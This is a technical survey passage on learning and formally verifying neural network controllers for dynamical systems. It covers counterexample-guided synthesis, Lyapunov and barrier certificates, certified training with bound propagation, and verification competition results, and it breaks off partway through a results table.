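Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, start with policies trained with standard reinforcement learning. The systems these policies control have random noise, so the requirement is that, with probability at least ρ, the system reaches a target set without first entering an unsafe set.

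The usual certificate for this is a function of the state that is at most 1 at every starting state and at least 1/(1 − ρ) at every unsafe state, and that decreases on average at each step until the system reaches the target. A gambler who starts with one pound and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ever holding a million pounds, and the same reasoning applies to the certificate. For ρ = 99.9999%, it must therefore rise from at most 1 at the starting states to at least a million at the unsafe ones.

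That makes the certificate very steep. The verifier checks the decrease at grid points and covers the gaps between them with a limit on how fast the functions can change, so a steep certificate needs a very fine grid. Badings and colleagues instead train the logarithm of the certificate, which only has to rise from 0 to about 13.8. In one of their examples, with ρ = 99.99%, this allows a grid more than 60 times coarser in each dimension. They also compute tighter limits on how fast the networks can change.

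The policies and certificates each have three hidden layers of 128 neurons. The table gives average times on one computer with a graphics card, not counting the initial training:

| Plant | State variables | Probability proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 99.9999% | 42 s |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | 99.9999% | 175 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 s |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 s |
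| Triple integrator | 3 | 99.9999% | 454 s |
| Planar robot | 3 | 99.99% | 400 s |

Without the two improvements, the same program took 721 seconds to prove 80% for the pendulum and could not reliably prove 90%. The full method was close to its limit with four state variables. On one such plant, it proved 99.99% within 90 minutes in only five of ten runs.

The initial training for these results already discouraged policies whose output changes too steeply, partly to make the proof easier. A second experiment left this out and used four standard reinforcement learning algorithms with their default settings on the two-dimensional plants, aiming for 99.9999%. Where the method succeeded, average times ranged from 55 seconds to about 12 minutes. Longer initial training tended to make certification slightly slower, and neither of the two certificate training settings tested worked on every plant.

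Despite the paper's title, these times include adjusting the policy as well as searching for a certificate. When the verifier finds violations, the training loop changes both, and Badings and colleagues say that they are effectively solving policy synthesis. The certified policy is therefore generally not the one that reinforcement learning produced. That is fine for an engineer who is still designing the controller, but the results do not show how long it would take to certify a fixed policy.

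## How does counterexample-guided synthesis work, and where does it stall?

Badings and colleagues retrained both policy and certificate whenever their verifier found a violation. This is an example of counterexample-guided synthesis, or CEGIS. The method never has to solve for unknown weights under a "for all x" condition. Training only has to satisfy the condition at a finite list of states, and the verifier only has to handle fixed weights. The loop has five steps:

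1. Train a controller and a certificate on an initial set of sampled states.
2. Search the region for states where the condition fails.
3. Add those states to the training set.
4. Retrain both networks and go back to step 2.
5. When the search finds no more violations, run a sound verifier on the whole region. If it finds a violation, go back to step 3.

Retraining takes many gradient steps, but each one takes little compute. Gradient ascent, which α,β-CROWN also uses to look for violations, can find counterexamples quickly but may miss some. A complete solver will find a counterexample if one exists but can take exponential time, so many loops use gradient ascent in most rounds and run the solver only at the end.

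For a plant with two state variables, a dense grid of samples can replace the search for counterexamples. In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020) trained a steering controller with 5 hidden neurons and a barrier function with 10 on a 256 × 256 grid of states, so an SMT solver had to check only the states between grid points. At the same spacing, 12 state variables would require about 10^29 points. Counterexamples keep the training set small because they add states only where the condition fails.

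### Why a repair can cause a new violation

In the earlier example with w = 2, the next state is −0.8x. The certificate V(x) = a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(−x) with a = 1 and b = 2 fails at x = 1, where V rises from 1 to 1.6. Suppose retraining fixes this by raising a to 3. V now falls from 3 to 1.6 at x = 1, but it rises from 2 to 2.4 at x = −1. Raising b to 4 fixes x = −1, but V then rises again at x = 1, from 3 to 3.2.

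Keeping both states in the training set ends the cycle, because any positive a and b that work at 1 and −1 work everywhere. Samples constrain a neural certificate much less at the states between them. Changing one weight can also shift the certificate's value over much of the region, so fixing a violation at one state can cause another far away.

### From dReal to bound propagation

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) introduced an early version of the loop in *Neural Lyapunov Control*. They searched for violations with dReal, an SMT solver that handles functions like sine and tanh within a small numerical tolerance. The tolerance can cause false alarms, but these only add harmless states to the training set. Good controllers were hard to find by gradient descent from random weights, so they started from a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard linear controller computed from a linear approximation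 of the plant around its target.

| Plant | State variables | Learning | Search for violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 25.5 s | 0.6 s |
| Path following | 2 | 36.3 s | 0.2 s |
| Two-link robot | 4 | 6,000 s | 458 s |
| Ducted fan (hovering aircraft) | 6 | 1,455 s | 51 s |

In these examples, learning took 13 to 180 times as long as the solver's search. But the problems were easy for a solver, because the certificates were two-layer tanh networks and the controllers were almost always linear. For the robot and the fan, Chang and colleagues also relaxed the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in dReal.

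*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports a more serious problem in the published code for the path-following result. The controller always outputs zero at the target, but the vehicle needs nonzero steering to stay on its circular path. The target is therefore not a resting point of the closed loop, so the proof of convergence to it fails. The solver could not detect this because its check leaves out a small ball around the target.

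In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021), Dai, Landry and colleagues used a MILP solver and made the controller a neural network as well. A MILP cannot encode the plant's sines exactly, so they trained another network to imitate the plant. In each round, the solver finds the state with the largest violation and usually finds other violating states along the way.

They compared two ways to use these states. One adds them to a growing training set, as described above. The other reduces the largest violation directly, without a training set. Once the solver finds the worst state, we know which ReLUs are active there, so we can write the violation as an explicit formula in the weights and compute its gradient. In the small example with a = 1 and b = 2, the worst state is x = 1 and the violation is 0.8b − a = 0.6. Four gradient steps of size 0.1 give a = 1.4 and b = 1.68, which satisfy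 the condition everywhere. But every step needs another solver run.

| Plant | State variables | Growing training set | Reducing the largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8.4 s | 224 s |
| Planar quadrotor (drone in a vertical plane) | 6 | 948 s | 1,005 s |
| Full quadrotor | 12 | no result in 5 days | 65.7 hours |

Dai and colleagues suspect that the growing training set failed on the largest plant because the networks overfitted, satisfying the condition at the stored states but violating it elsewhere. Covering 12 dimensions would take a huge number of states. On the planar quadrotor, the training loss fluctuated wildly with the growing set and fell steadily with the other method. The evidence is thin, since there were only three runs on the full quadrotor, and they call the comparison inconclusive. The average for the planar quadrotor also leaves out two runs with the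 growing set that timed out after six hours.

These times are for small regions. Larger ones took up to three hours for the pendulum and a day for the planar quadrotor. Training for the pendulum began with a small box and enlarged it in stages, starting each stage from the previous weights. The verified neural controller for the planar quadrotor also performed well, reaching the target in 9,996 of 10,000 simulated flights, compared with 8,078 for an LQR controller.

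Dai and colleagues name the MILP solver as the bottleneck, although it was not the bottleneck in Chang and colleagues' timings. The solver also limited how accurately Dai and colleagues could model the full quadrotor, because a more accurate neural-network model would have been too large for it. Their proof covers only the network model, and the Lyapunov function V sometimes rose in simulations with the quadrotor's real equations.

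Later systems used the solver less. In *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, Wu, Clark and colleagues (2023) combined MILP verification with gradient-based searches during training. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) found counterexamples by gradient search and verified the result with the bound-propagation tool α,β-CROWN.

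Dai and colleagues required V to decrease on the whole training box, and then certified only the largest level set that fits inside it. Yang and colleagues also changed this condition by adding a check that the state stays in the box, which allows the certified region to extend to the box's edges. When Li and colleagues ran this method five times on each of seven plants, training succeeded every time on four of them, including the planar quadrotor, and three or four times on each of the others.

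### Starting from a controller that almost works

Most of these systems depend on a good starting point, such as an LQR controller or a policy from reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues' 2025 method produces the starting point in a first training stage and removes the remaining counterexamples in a second.

The first stage is based on a theorem by the mathematician Vladimir Zubov. Put the target at zero, and let φ(t, x) be the state at time t after a start at x. For positive constants a and p, define

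W(x) = tanh(a·∫₀^∞ ‖φ(t, x)‖^p dt)

The integral adds up the distance from the target over the whole trajectory. It is finite if the trajectory settles fast enough and infinite if it never settles, so W is below 1 inside the region of attraction and equal to 1 outside. For example, a state that changes at the rate −x + x³ returns to zero from any start between −1 and 1, and grows without limit from any start farther out. With a = 1 and p = 2, W(x) = x²/(2 − x²) inside the region. This is 0.14 at x = 0.5 and 0.68 at x = 0.9, and reaches 1 at the edge, x = 1.

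Li and colleagues train the certificate to resemble W while they train the controller to reduce it. Computing the integral exactly would require simulating every trajectory until it settles, so they simulate about 0.05 seconds and use the certificate's estimate for the rest.

The certificate also guides the choice of training states. A gradient search collects some states where the certificate's value is below a threshold and others where it is close to 1. Both are needed because training only on states outside the current region could shrink it toward the target, while training only on states inside does nothing to enlarge it. Random sampling would rarely provide both kinds, since the final region for the cart-pole (a pole balanced on a moving cart) fills less than 1% of the training box.

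The training box also grows. At regular intervals, the program simulates trajectories that start inside the current region, keeps those that converge, and expands the box to include the farthest states they reach.

The second stage is a counterexample loop with gradient search. It stores only the worst violations and penalizes large changes to the certificate's level sets, so that repairs do not destroy the region from the first stage. Li and colleagues tested what each part contributes on two plants:

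| Training | Cart-pole | Planar quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages | proof | no violation found by gradient search |
| First stage only | simulated trajectories converge | simulated trajectories converge |
| Counterexample stage only | fails all checks | fails all checks |
| Both stages, random sampling | fails all checks | fails all checks |

Each entry gives the strongest check its controllers passed, and every successful entry had a 100% success rate. Without the first stage, counterexamples accumulate faster than training can remove them. The first stage alone produces controllers that work in simulation but still have violations. The counterexample loop therefore works well for repairing a controller but poorly for finding one from scratch. This does not show that the earlier systems would fail, because they had better starting points than the counterexample-only runs.

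The regions of attraction were much larger than those of earlier methods. Li and colleagues put the gain in volume at 5 to 150,000 times, although against the best baseline on each plant it starts at 2.3:

| Plant | State variables | Volume relative to best baseline | Strongest check passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 2.3 | proof |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 6 | proof |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 330 | proof |
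| Planar take-off aircraft | 6 | 380 | gradient search |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 150,000 | gradient search |
| Full quadrotor | 12 | no baseline | simulation |

Measuring the gain by volume makes it look larger in high dimensions. A factor of 150,000 in six dimensions means the region is about seven times as wide in each direction, compared with about 2.4 times for the pendulum. That is still a large improvement, but the largest gains are unproven. For the planar quadrotor, α,β-CROWN took 58 hours and proved only that trajectories starting in a smaller set never leave that set. For the full quadrotor, longer gradient searches often still found violations after extended counterexample training, even though more than a million simulated trajectories all converged.

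Li and colleagues also report that verification was 40 to 10,000 times faster with α,β-CROWN than with dReal. In their published times, the speedup ranges from 30 on a path-tracking problem to 10,000 on an oscillator, which took dReal 11 hours and α,β-CROWN 4 seconds. All these comparisons are on plants with two state variables. On the cart-pole, α,β-CROWN took 21 hours and dReal gave no answer.

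Part of the speed comes from tighter bounds on the derivatives of tanh and similar functions, which the continuous-time condition requires. The verifier also avoids restarting when it finds a violation near the edge of the region. It shrinks the region just enough to exclude the violation and continues, because its proofs for earlier boxes still hold. Earlier tools repeated the whole verification for each candidate region size.

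### Systems from 2026

*Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) still uses an SMT solver, dReal, inside the loop. The method estimates the plant's equations from measurements and first trains the certificate to resemble a bowl-shaped quadratic function. dReal checks the region only after searches that take little compute find no more violations. If dReal reports a small box that may contain a violation, the program samples states around the box and adds the violating ones to the training set. This produced controllers for a chaotic system and a magnetically levitated ball, each with three state variables. Each network had one hidden layer of 80 neurons.

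Hu and colleagues also try to prove what happens near the target, which earlier systems often left out. In a small ball-shaped region around the target, they approximate the plant with a linear model and bound the error. The argument is sound if that bound is correct, but they estimate it from sampled states, so this part of the proof is not fully rigorous. For the chaotic system, the argument would cover a region eight times as wide as necessary, which leaves plenty of room for error. The margin is smaller for the levitated ball, where the region would be only about 1.5 times as wide as necessary.

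Other work gives the certificate a shape that rules out some violations in advance. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* compares several designs, each with a ReLU controller of 177 parameters. Every run starts by imitating an LQR controller, because joint training from random weights often fails. The table shows the average number of rounds of training and verification before the proof succeeded:

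| Certificate | Positive by construction | Pendulum | Path tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReLU network | no | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| ReLU network plus a small multiple of the state's size | yes | 9.4 | 7.2 |
| Convex network, two versions | yes | 5.3 and 5.4 | 4.2 and 3.4 |
| PLNet | yes | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Fixed quadratic function | yes | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A Lyapunov function has to be positive away from the target. The second design guarantees this in advance, yet it needed the most rounds. PLNet also keeps the certificate between two quadratic bowls, which prevents flat or very steep stretches. This probably explains most of its advantage. PLNet's quadratic form makes each verification problem harder, so its total time on the pendulum was about the same as a plain network's (259 against 243 seconds), but its certified region was more than three times as large. Both plants have only two state variables.

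*PolarNet* (2026) guarantees that the certificate V has only one critical point (a point where its slope is zero). In continuous time, no controller can make V decrease at a critical point, so an extra one away from the target would be a violation that only changing the certificate could remove.

*Neural-NPV Control* (2026) applies the loop to plants that vary with a parameter, so the search for violations has to cover the parameter as well as the state. The method uses gradient search because MILP and SMT solvers would require too much computation.

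### Does the loop have to end?

For some certificates, the number of rounds is bounded. Suppose we search for b between 0 and 10, with w = 2 again and a fixed at 1. Acceptable values lie between 0.8 and 1.25. The midpoint, b = 5, fails at x = 1, where the condition is 0.8b < 1, and this counterexample rules out every b ≥ 1.25. The midpoint of the remaining interval, 0.625, fails at x = −1, which rules out every b ≤ 0.8. The next midpoint, 1.025, passes. Each failure removes at least half of the interval, and the acceptable part is 0.45 wide, so at most four candidates can fail.

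The same idea works with n unknown coefficients if the policy is fixed and the condition at each state is linear in the coefficients. Quadratic functions, polynomials of a fixed degree and piecewise-linear functions with fixed pieces all qualify. Each counterexample then cuts the set of remaining coefficients along a flat plane. If the candidate is the set's centre of gravity, a theorem by Branko Grünbaum guarantees that the cut removes at least 37% of the volume. Suppose the search starts in a ball of radius R and the acceptable coefficients include a ball of radius r. The number of failed candidates is then at most about

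2.2·n·ln(R/r)

With R/r = 1,000, the limit is about 90 candidates for six coefficients and 15,000 for 1,001. Computing the exact centre of gravity is hard, so practical methods use other centres with similar guarantees. If the verifier settles every candidate and more fail than the limit allows, no acceptable ball of radius r exists, so the loop can also give a negative answer.

Chang and colleagues note that earlier loops with polynomial certificates could not also learn an explicit controller, because the combined condition is bilinear. With a neural certificate, the loop is no longer guaranteed to terminate, even for a fixed policy. The weights that survive a counterexample need not form a convex set, so there may be no centre whose failure removes a fixed share of them. Gradient descent also keeps no record of the weights that earlier counterexamples ruled out. Even a method that never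 tried the same weights twice could need up to about 10^5,000 attempts for the pendulum controller and PLNet certificate, which together have 519 parameters of 32 bits each.

A different argument gives a limit on the number of counterexamples that does not depend on the number of weights. It assumes that training always satisfies the condition at every stored state with some margin, and that the networks are never steeper than a fixed limit. Any new violation must then be at least some distance d from every stored state. If every state variable runs from −1 to 1 and d is 0.1, there can be at most 21^n counterexamples with n state variables, which is 441 for two and about 7 × 10^15 for twelve. Gradient descent does not guarantee the first assumption, because it can get stuck before it satisfies the condition at every stored state.

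In practice, these programs stop when they succeed or run out of time. Hu and colleagues' algorithm has no limit on the number of rounds, and the comparison of structured certificates stops each run after 15 minutes.

The loop can also stall when gradient search finds no violation but the verifier's bounds are still too loose for a proof. The verifier then returns "unknown", which provides no state to add to the training set. In their 2026 tutorial, Li and colleagues warn that counterexample training can produce networks that are hard to verify. The training loss depends only on violations at individual states, so it does not train the networks to be easier to bound.

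## Does training against proved bounds close the gap?

A counterexample loop trains on individual states, but the final proof needs bounds over whole boxes of states. Certified training removes this mismatch by using the verifier's bound as the training loss. The bound is a function of the weights, so gradient descent can lower it.

For the example controller with a general weight w and lower slope 1, bound propagation gives

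x′ ≤ (1.2 − 1.5w)x + 0.5w

On [−1, 1], the largest value of the right-hand side is 1.2 − w if w is at most 0.8, and 2w − 1.2 if w is larger. At w = 0.1 it is 1.1, so the proof fails. The gradient with respect to w is −1 there, so a step of size 0.2 raises w to 0.3 and lowers the bound to 0.9. The lower bound is −0.9 by symmetry. These bounds prove the new controller safe at every state, without anyone having to find a state where the old one failed.

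Finding the worst state exactly would require solving an NP-hard problem at every training step. Bound propagation replaces this search with one backward pass per box, which takes about as long as computing a gradient. It also removes the "for all x" from the search for weights. With a fixed list of boxes, one bound calculation per box can confirm a candidate w, so finding weights that pass is in NP instead of Σ2P. Finding them can still be hard, because the bound is generally not a convex function of the weights.

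The catch is that training can only succeed with weights that the bound is tight enough to certify:

| Bound on x′ | Weights it certifies |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.2 to 2.2 |
| Lines, best slope for each w | 0.2 to 2.0 |
| Lines, slope 1 | 0.2 to 1.1 |
| Intervals, four boxes | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Intervals, one box | none |

A loose bound can also favour a worse controller. With w = 1.2, every state reaches zero in one step, but the bound from linear relaxation is lowest at w = 0.8, even with the best slope for each w. Interval arithmetic on a single box gives an upper bound of 1.2 + w, so minimizing it over nonnegative weights sets w = 0, which switches the controller off.

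### Splitting hard regions during training

Shi and colleagues developed CT-BaB, which stands for certified training with branch and bound. They describe it as the first certified training method for Lyapunov-stable controllers. It expresses the whole Lyapunov condition as one number per state:

g(x) = min{ρ − V(x), e(x)}

Here e(x) is the sum of how far V(x′) exceeds (1 − κ)·V(x) and how far x′ lies outside the training box. So g(x) is positive only if x is inside the claimed region of attraction and the next step breaks the condition. Training lowers an upper bound on g over each box of states.

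Most earlier certified training dealt with small neighbourhoods around individual examples. A Lyapunov condition has to hold over the whole operating region, where a single bound would be extremely loose. CT-BaB therefore starts with a coarse grid of boxes and treats each box as a training example. After every pass through the data, it halves each box whose bound is still positive, cutting along whichever coordinate gives the lowest total loss on the two halves. The boxes end up smaller where the condition is harder to prove.

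The loss rewards a large region of attraction and also includes a small penalty for the worst violation that gradient search finds in each box. This penalty quickly removes most real violations, and training against the bounds then makes the remaining cases provable.

When training ends, up to 6% of the boxes still lack a proof. α,β-CROWN then verifies the whole region, so the guarantee does not depend on training having worked. It can start from the boxes that training created instead of splitting the region from scratch.

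Shi and colleagues compared CT-BaB with the counterexample method of Yang and colleagues. Each entry gives training time plus verification time, and the last column compares the volumes of the certified regions:

| Plant | State variables | Counterexamples | CT-BaB | Region with CT-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8.4 min + 33 s | 1.7 min + 1.8 s | 2.1 times as large |
| Path tracking | 2 | 12.4 min + 39 s | 3.3 min + 3.0 s | 1.1 times |
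| Pendulum, output feedback | 4 | 7.3 min + 94 s | 11.8 min + 5.3 s | 2.0 times |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 8.1 min + 1.1 h | 1.5 h + 49 s | 16 times |
| Planar quadrotor, output feedback | 8 | 7.5 min + 8.9 h | 2.0 h + 0.8 h | 164 times |

With output feedback, a second network estimates the state from sensor readings, and the proof must also cover its estimation errors, which add variables.

On the planar quadrotor with full state feedback, CT-BaB made verification 80 times faster, but the total time rose from 1.24 to 1.51 hours because the work moved from verification into training. With output feedback, verification became 11 times faster, but the total time fell only to about a third, from 9.02 to 2.8 hours.

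Reusing the training boxes accounts for much of the speedup in verification. Without them, α,β-CROWN took 144 seconds on the quadrotor with state feedback, still far less than 1.1 hours. With output feedback, it had not finished after 12 hours, longer than the 8.9 hours for the counterexample-trained controller. The region it had to verify was 164 times as large, so the longer time doesn't show that the network was harder to verify.

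In eight dimensions, a factor of 164 in volume means a region about 1.9 times as wide in each direction. For the six-dimensional quadrotor, the factor of 16 corresponds to about 1.6 times. These are real improvements, and unlike the largest regions from Li and colleagues' two-stage method, they come with complete proofs. (Their method works in continuous time and CT-BaB in discrete time, so the results are not directly comparable.)

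Computation grows quickly with dimension, as the number of boxes shows. For the quadrotor with state feedback, training began with about 46,000 boxes and ended with 29 million, and the verifier then examined another 154 million. With output feedback, the verifier examined 2.7 billion. The controllers had only eight neurons in each hidden layer, and the Lyapunov functions for the larger plants were quadratic. Shi and colleagues say the method's main limitation is its restriction to low-dimensional systems, and they suggest splitting on the networks' internal activations as well as on the state.

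*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests verifiers on a controller and Lyapunov function trained with CT-BaB for the planar quadrotor. The benchmark replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network, so the proofs apply to that approximation.

### Bounds on trajectories and barrier functions

Bounds can also guide training toward a task such as reaching a goal without hitting obstacles. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) computes boxes that contain every possible state at each of the next 20 to 40 steps. The training loss rewards boxes near the goal and penalizes box volume and overlap with obstacles.

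The volume penalty strongly affects how easy the policy is to verify. Chaudhury and colleagues trained two policies for a simple wheeled robot, one with a strong penalty and one with a weak penalty. The robot behaved almost identically under both, but the computed boxes were much tighter with the strong penalty. Two policies can therefore be about equally safe in practice even if only one can be proved safe quickly.

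In another run, the box for step 23 lay inside the box for step 22, which proves that the robot never leaves the step 22 box once it enters. But that box was about 5.5 units long and the goal region was one unit long, so the robot is guaranteed to stay near the goal region but not necessarily inside it.

The same approach worked for a simplified quadrotor with six state variables. The boxes bounding its possible states avoided two obstacles over 20 steps. The proof covers starting positions within a cube one unit wide, not a whole operating region.

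*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses a loss that bounds the violation of the barrier conditions over every part of the region, so a certificate is proved valid once the loss reaches zero. On most of its benchmarks this took only a few passes of training, while the counterexample tool FOSSIL often needed many rounds of up to 1,000 passes each. The certificate networks were again small, with five to ten hidden neurons in the ablation tests.

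### The price in accuracy

Image classification gives the clearest measurements of the drawbacks of certified training. The standard benchmark, CIFAR-10, consists of small colour photographs in ten classes. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that no allowed change to the pixels can make the answer wrong. A radius of 2/255 allows each colour value to change by up to about 0.8% of its range, and a radius of 8/255 by up to about 3%.

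*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports the highest certified accuracy among the ReLU networks it compares. Its method, AD-CERT, first trains a teacher network on the worst image changes that gradient search finds, which is called adversarial training. A second network with the same architecture then learns to match the teacher's answers, even on altered images, while training with an interval bound makes its robustness provable. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) uses a similar teacher, but the second network learns to imitate the teacher's internal features.

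| Training method | Ordinary accuracy, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Ordinary accuracy, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 88.7% | about 0 | 73.6% | about 0 |
| MTL-IBP, in a 2025 benchmark | 78.8% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| CC-Dist (De Palma) | 81.6% | 64.4% | 55.2% | 35.1% |
| AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| SortNet, a special architecture | 67.7% | 56.9% | 54.8% | 40.4% |

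AD-CERT's ordinary accuracy is 9.5 percentage points below its teacher's at the smaller radius and almost 20 points below at the larger one. The teacher was already less accurate than the best ordinary classifiers, which exceeded 95% on this dataset by 2019, because of its own trade-off of some accuracy for robustness.

In return, the AD-CERT network is far easier to verify than its teacher. At the smaller radius, a strong collection of attacks fails on 68.4% of images for the AD-CERT network, and the verifier proves 65.1% robust, which leaves about 3% with neither a successful attack nor a proof. The same attacks fail on 72.4% of images for the teacher, but the verifier proved none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. De Palma tested similar teachers on 500 images and could certify 1.2% at the smaller radius and none at the larger.

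Progress has been slow at the larger radius. In 2018 the best certified accuracy was 32.0% (with an ordinary accuracy of 49.5%), and the ReLU networks in the table have improved on this by less than four points. Some of the reported gains may also come from tuning. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) systematically tuned several methods and often beat published results. They found that recent advances were smaller than claimed, especially at larger radii, and that no method was best at every trade-off between ordinary and certified accuracy.

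These percentages probably overstate how much performance small controllers lose. An image in this benchmark has 3,072 input values, so a verifier cannot split the input region into small boxes as CT-BaB does. Chaudhury and colleagues' two policies also behaved almost identically despite very different bounds. But Shi and colleagues do not report how well their controllers perform beyond stability and the size of the region, so the loss for controllers remains largely unmeasured.

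### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Tighter bounds prove more about a fixed network, so they ought to be better for training too. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, found the opposite. They trained the same network for handwritten digits with several kinds of bounds. Tightness here measures how much each bound can certify on an ordinarily trained network:

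| Bound used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| Exact linear layers, intervals for unstable ReLUs (hBox) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| Lines at the end, intervals in hidden layers (CROWN-IBP) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Parallel lines (DeepZ) | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| Lines with a lower slope of 0 or 1 (CROWN) | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The optimization is at fault. hBox is provably tighter than intervals on every network, so it certifies everything that intervals certify. Jovanović and colleagues prove that a perfect optimizer would therefore do at least as well with hBox as with intervals. Gradient descent did worse with hBox, which means it found worse weights.

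One reason is that some tight bounds jump when the weights change slightly. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, give an example with one neuron:

y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, for x from −1 to 1

For w below 1, the true minimum of y is 1. CROWN uses a lower line with slope 0 if the ReLU's input range extends further below zero than above it, and slope 1 if it extends further above. As w goes from slightly negative to slightly positive, CROWN switches from slope 0 to slope 1, and its bound drops from the correct value, 1, to w, which is almost 0. The gradient on either side does not reflect this jump. The interval bound is continuous and, for this single neuron, exact.

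Tight bounds can also be very sensitive to small changes in the weights, which creates local minima where training gets stuck. Interval bounds change more smoothly. Training with them also changes the network so that the intervals become tighter. Melis and colleagues note that training with the other bounds does not have this effect.

Balauca and colleagues reduce both problems by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights. In one comparison, this raised certified accuracy with CROWN's bounds from 90.0% to 91.9%, slightly above the 91.2% for ordinary interval training. The noise has to be large enough to smooth out the jumps without flattening the loss. So tight bounds can help in training, but the leading methods for ReLU image classifiers still use intervals.

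Most of these methods also weaken the interval bound on purpose. MTL-IBP, for example, minimizes a weighted average of the loss on an attacked image and the interval bound on the worst loss. This average may be lower than the true worst loss, so it is not a guaranteed upper bound. That is harmless as long as a sound verifier checks the finished network.

CT-BaB is an exception to this pattern. It trains successfully with lines, using intervals only to bound the hidden layers. This is probably because most ReLUs are stable on its small boxes. A stable ReLU needs no choice between lines, so it causes no jumps.

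### Certifiable networks exist but are hard to construct

Despite the low certified accuracies, networks that are both accurate and easy to certify do exist, as Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) prove in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*. For any continuous function on a bounded, closed region and any error δ > 0, some ReLU network approximates the function so well that interval arithmetic on the network gives the function's range on every box in the region to within δ.

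This is possible because different networks can compute the same function. The next state 0.7x can be written as 1.2x − 0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x), for which interval arithmetic gives the bounds [−1.7, 1.7] when x is in [−1, 1]. It can also be written as 0.7·ReLU(x) − 0.7·ReLU(−x), for which interval arithmetic gives the exact range, [−0.7, 0.7].

The proof cuts the function's graph into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and builds a small network for each slice. Each network outputs 1 where the function is clearly above its slice and 0 where it is clearly below, and its output always stays between 0 and 1. On any box, interval arithmetic is therefore exact for all slices except at most two near the function's minimum there and two near its maximum, so the error at each end is at most δ.

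If certified training fails to match an accurate and robust network, either the architecture is too small or the optimizer did not find the right weights. The theorem does not establish which, and the construction is not a practical alternative because the network's size grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

The theorem also covers only the network, not the plant. In the example, the plant contributes 1.2x, which ranges from −1.2 to 1.2. If a verifier bounds the action u separately, it has to add the two ranges. To keep the sum within [−1, 1], every value of u would have to be both at most −0.2 and at least 0.2, which is impossible. No policy network can pass this check on a single box, however tight its interval bounds are, so the verifier has to split the region or track how u depends on x.

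In *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) extend the existence theorem to most common activation functions and ask how hard such networks are to construct. They study the simpler problem of estimating, to within δ, the minimum and maximum of a given network whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. Answering ½ always works when δ is at least ½, but the problem is both NP-hard and coNP-hard for any smaller δ.

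Their proof, like Sälzer and Lange's, encodes a 3-SAT formula as a network, but their network's maximum output is close to 1 if the formula has a solution and close to 0 otherwise. Even a rough estimate of the maximum therefore shows whether the formula has a solution.

Unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can turn every network into an equivalent one that interval analysis can certify. If one existed, a single interval pass through the new network would estimate the range of the original, which is an NP-hard problem. The same limit applies to any bounding method that runs in polynomial time, and it holds even when the original network is already robust.

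For networks with finite-precision inputs, Wang and colleagues call range estimation "Δ2-intermediate", meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem in NP and coNP but lies in both Σ2P and its complementary class, Π2P. It is therefore probably easier than the hardest problems in Σ2P, such as Marro and Lombardi's search for robust parameters. A few NP questions of the form "does the output ever exceed 0.5?" are enough to narrow down the maximum. But constructing a certifiable network is at least as hard as range estimation, and could be harder.

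The hardness result applies to copying the behaviour of an arbitrary given network. Certified training can instead learn a different function that is easier to certify, and the lower accuracy on images suggests that it often does.

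## How large is the gap in practice?

Tools entered in verification competitions now verify networks with millions of parameters. Synthesis methods have proved properties of controllers with at most a few hundred neurons, mostly for plants with fewer than ten state variables. This comparison overstates the gap because verification and synthesis researchers prove different kinds of property. Experiments within a single framework are better evidence, and the gap they find ranges from none to a factor of about 150.

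### What verifiers can settle

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 13 tools ran on cloud machines of equal cost. Each problem consisted of a network, an input region, a condition on the output and a time limit. α,β-CROWN came first, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems (94%) with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 refutations. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

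| Problem set | Inputs | Parameters | Average time limit | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control certificates (Cersyve) | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | about 90 s | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
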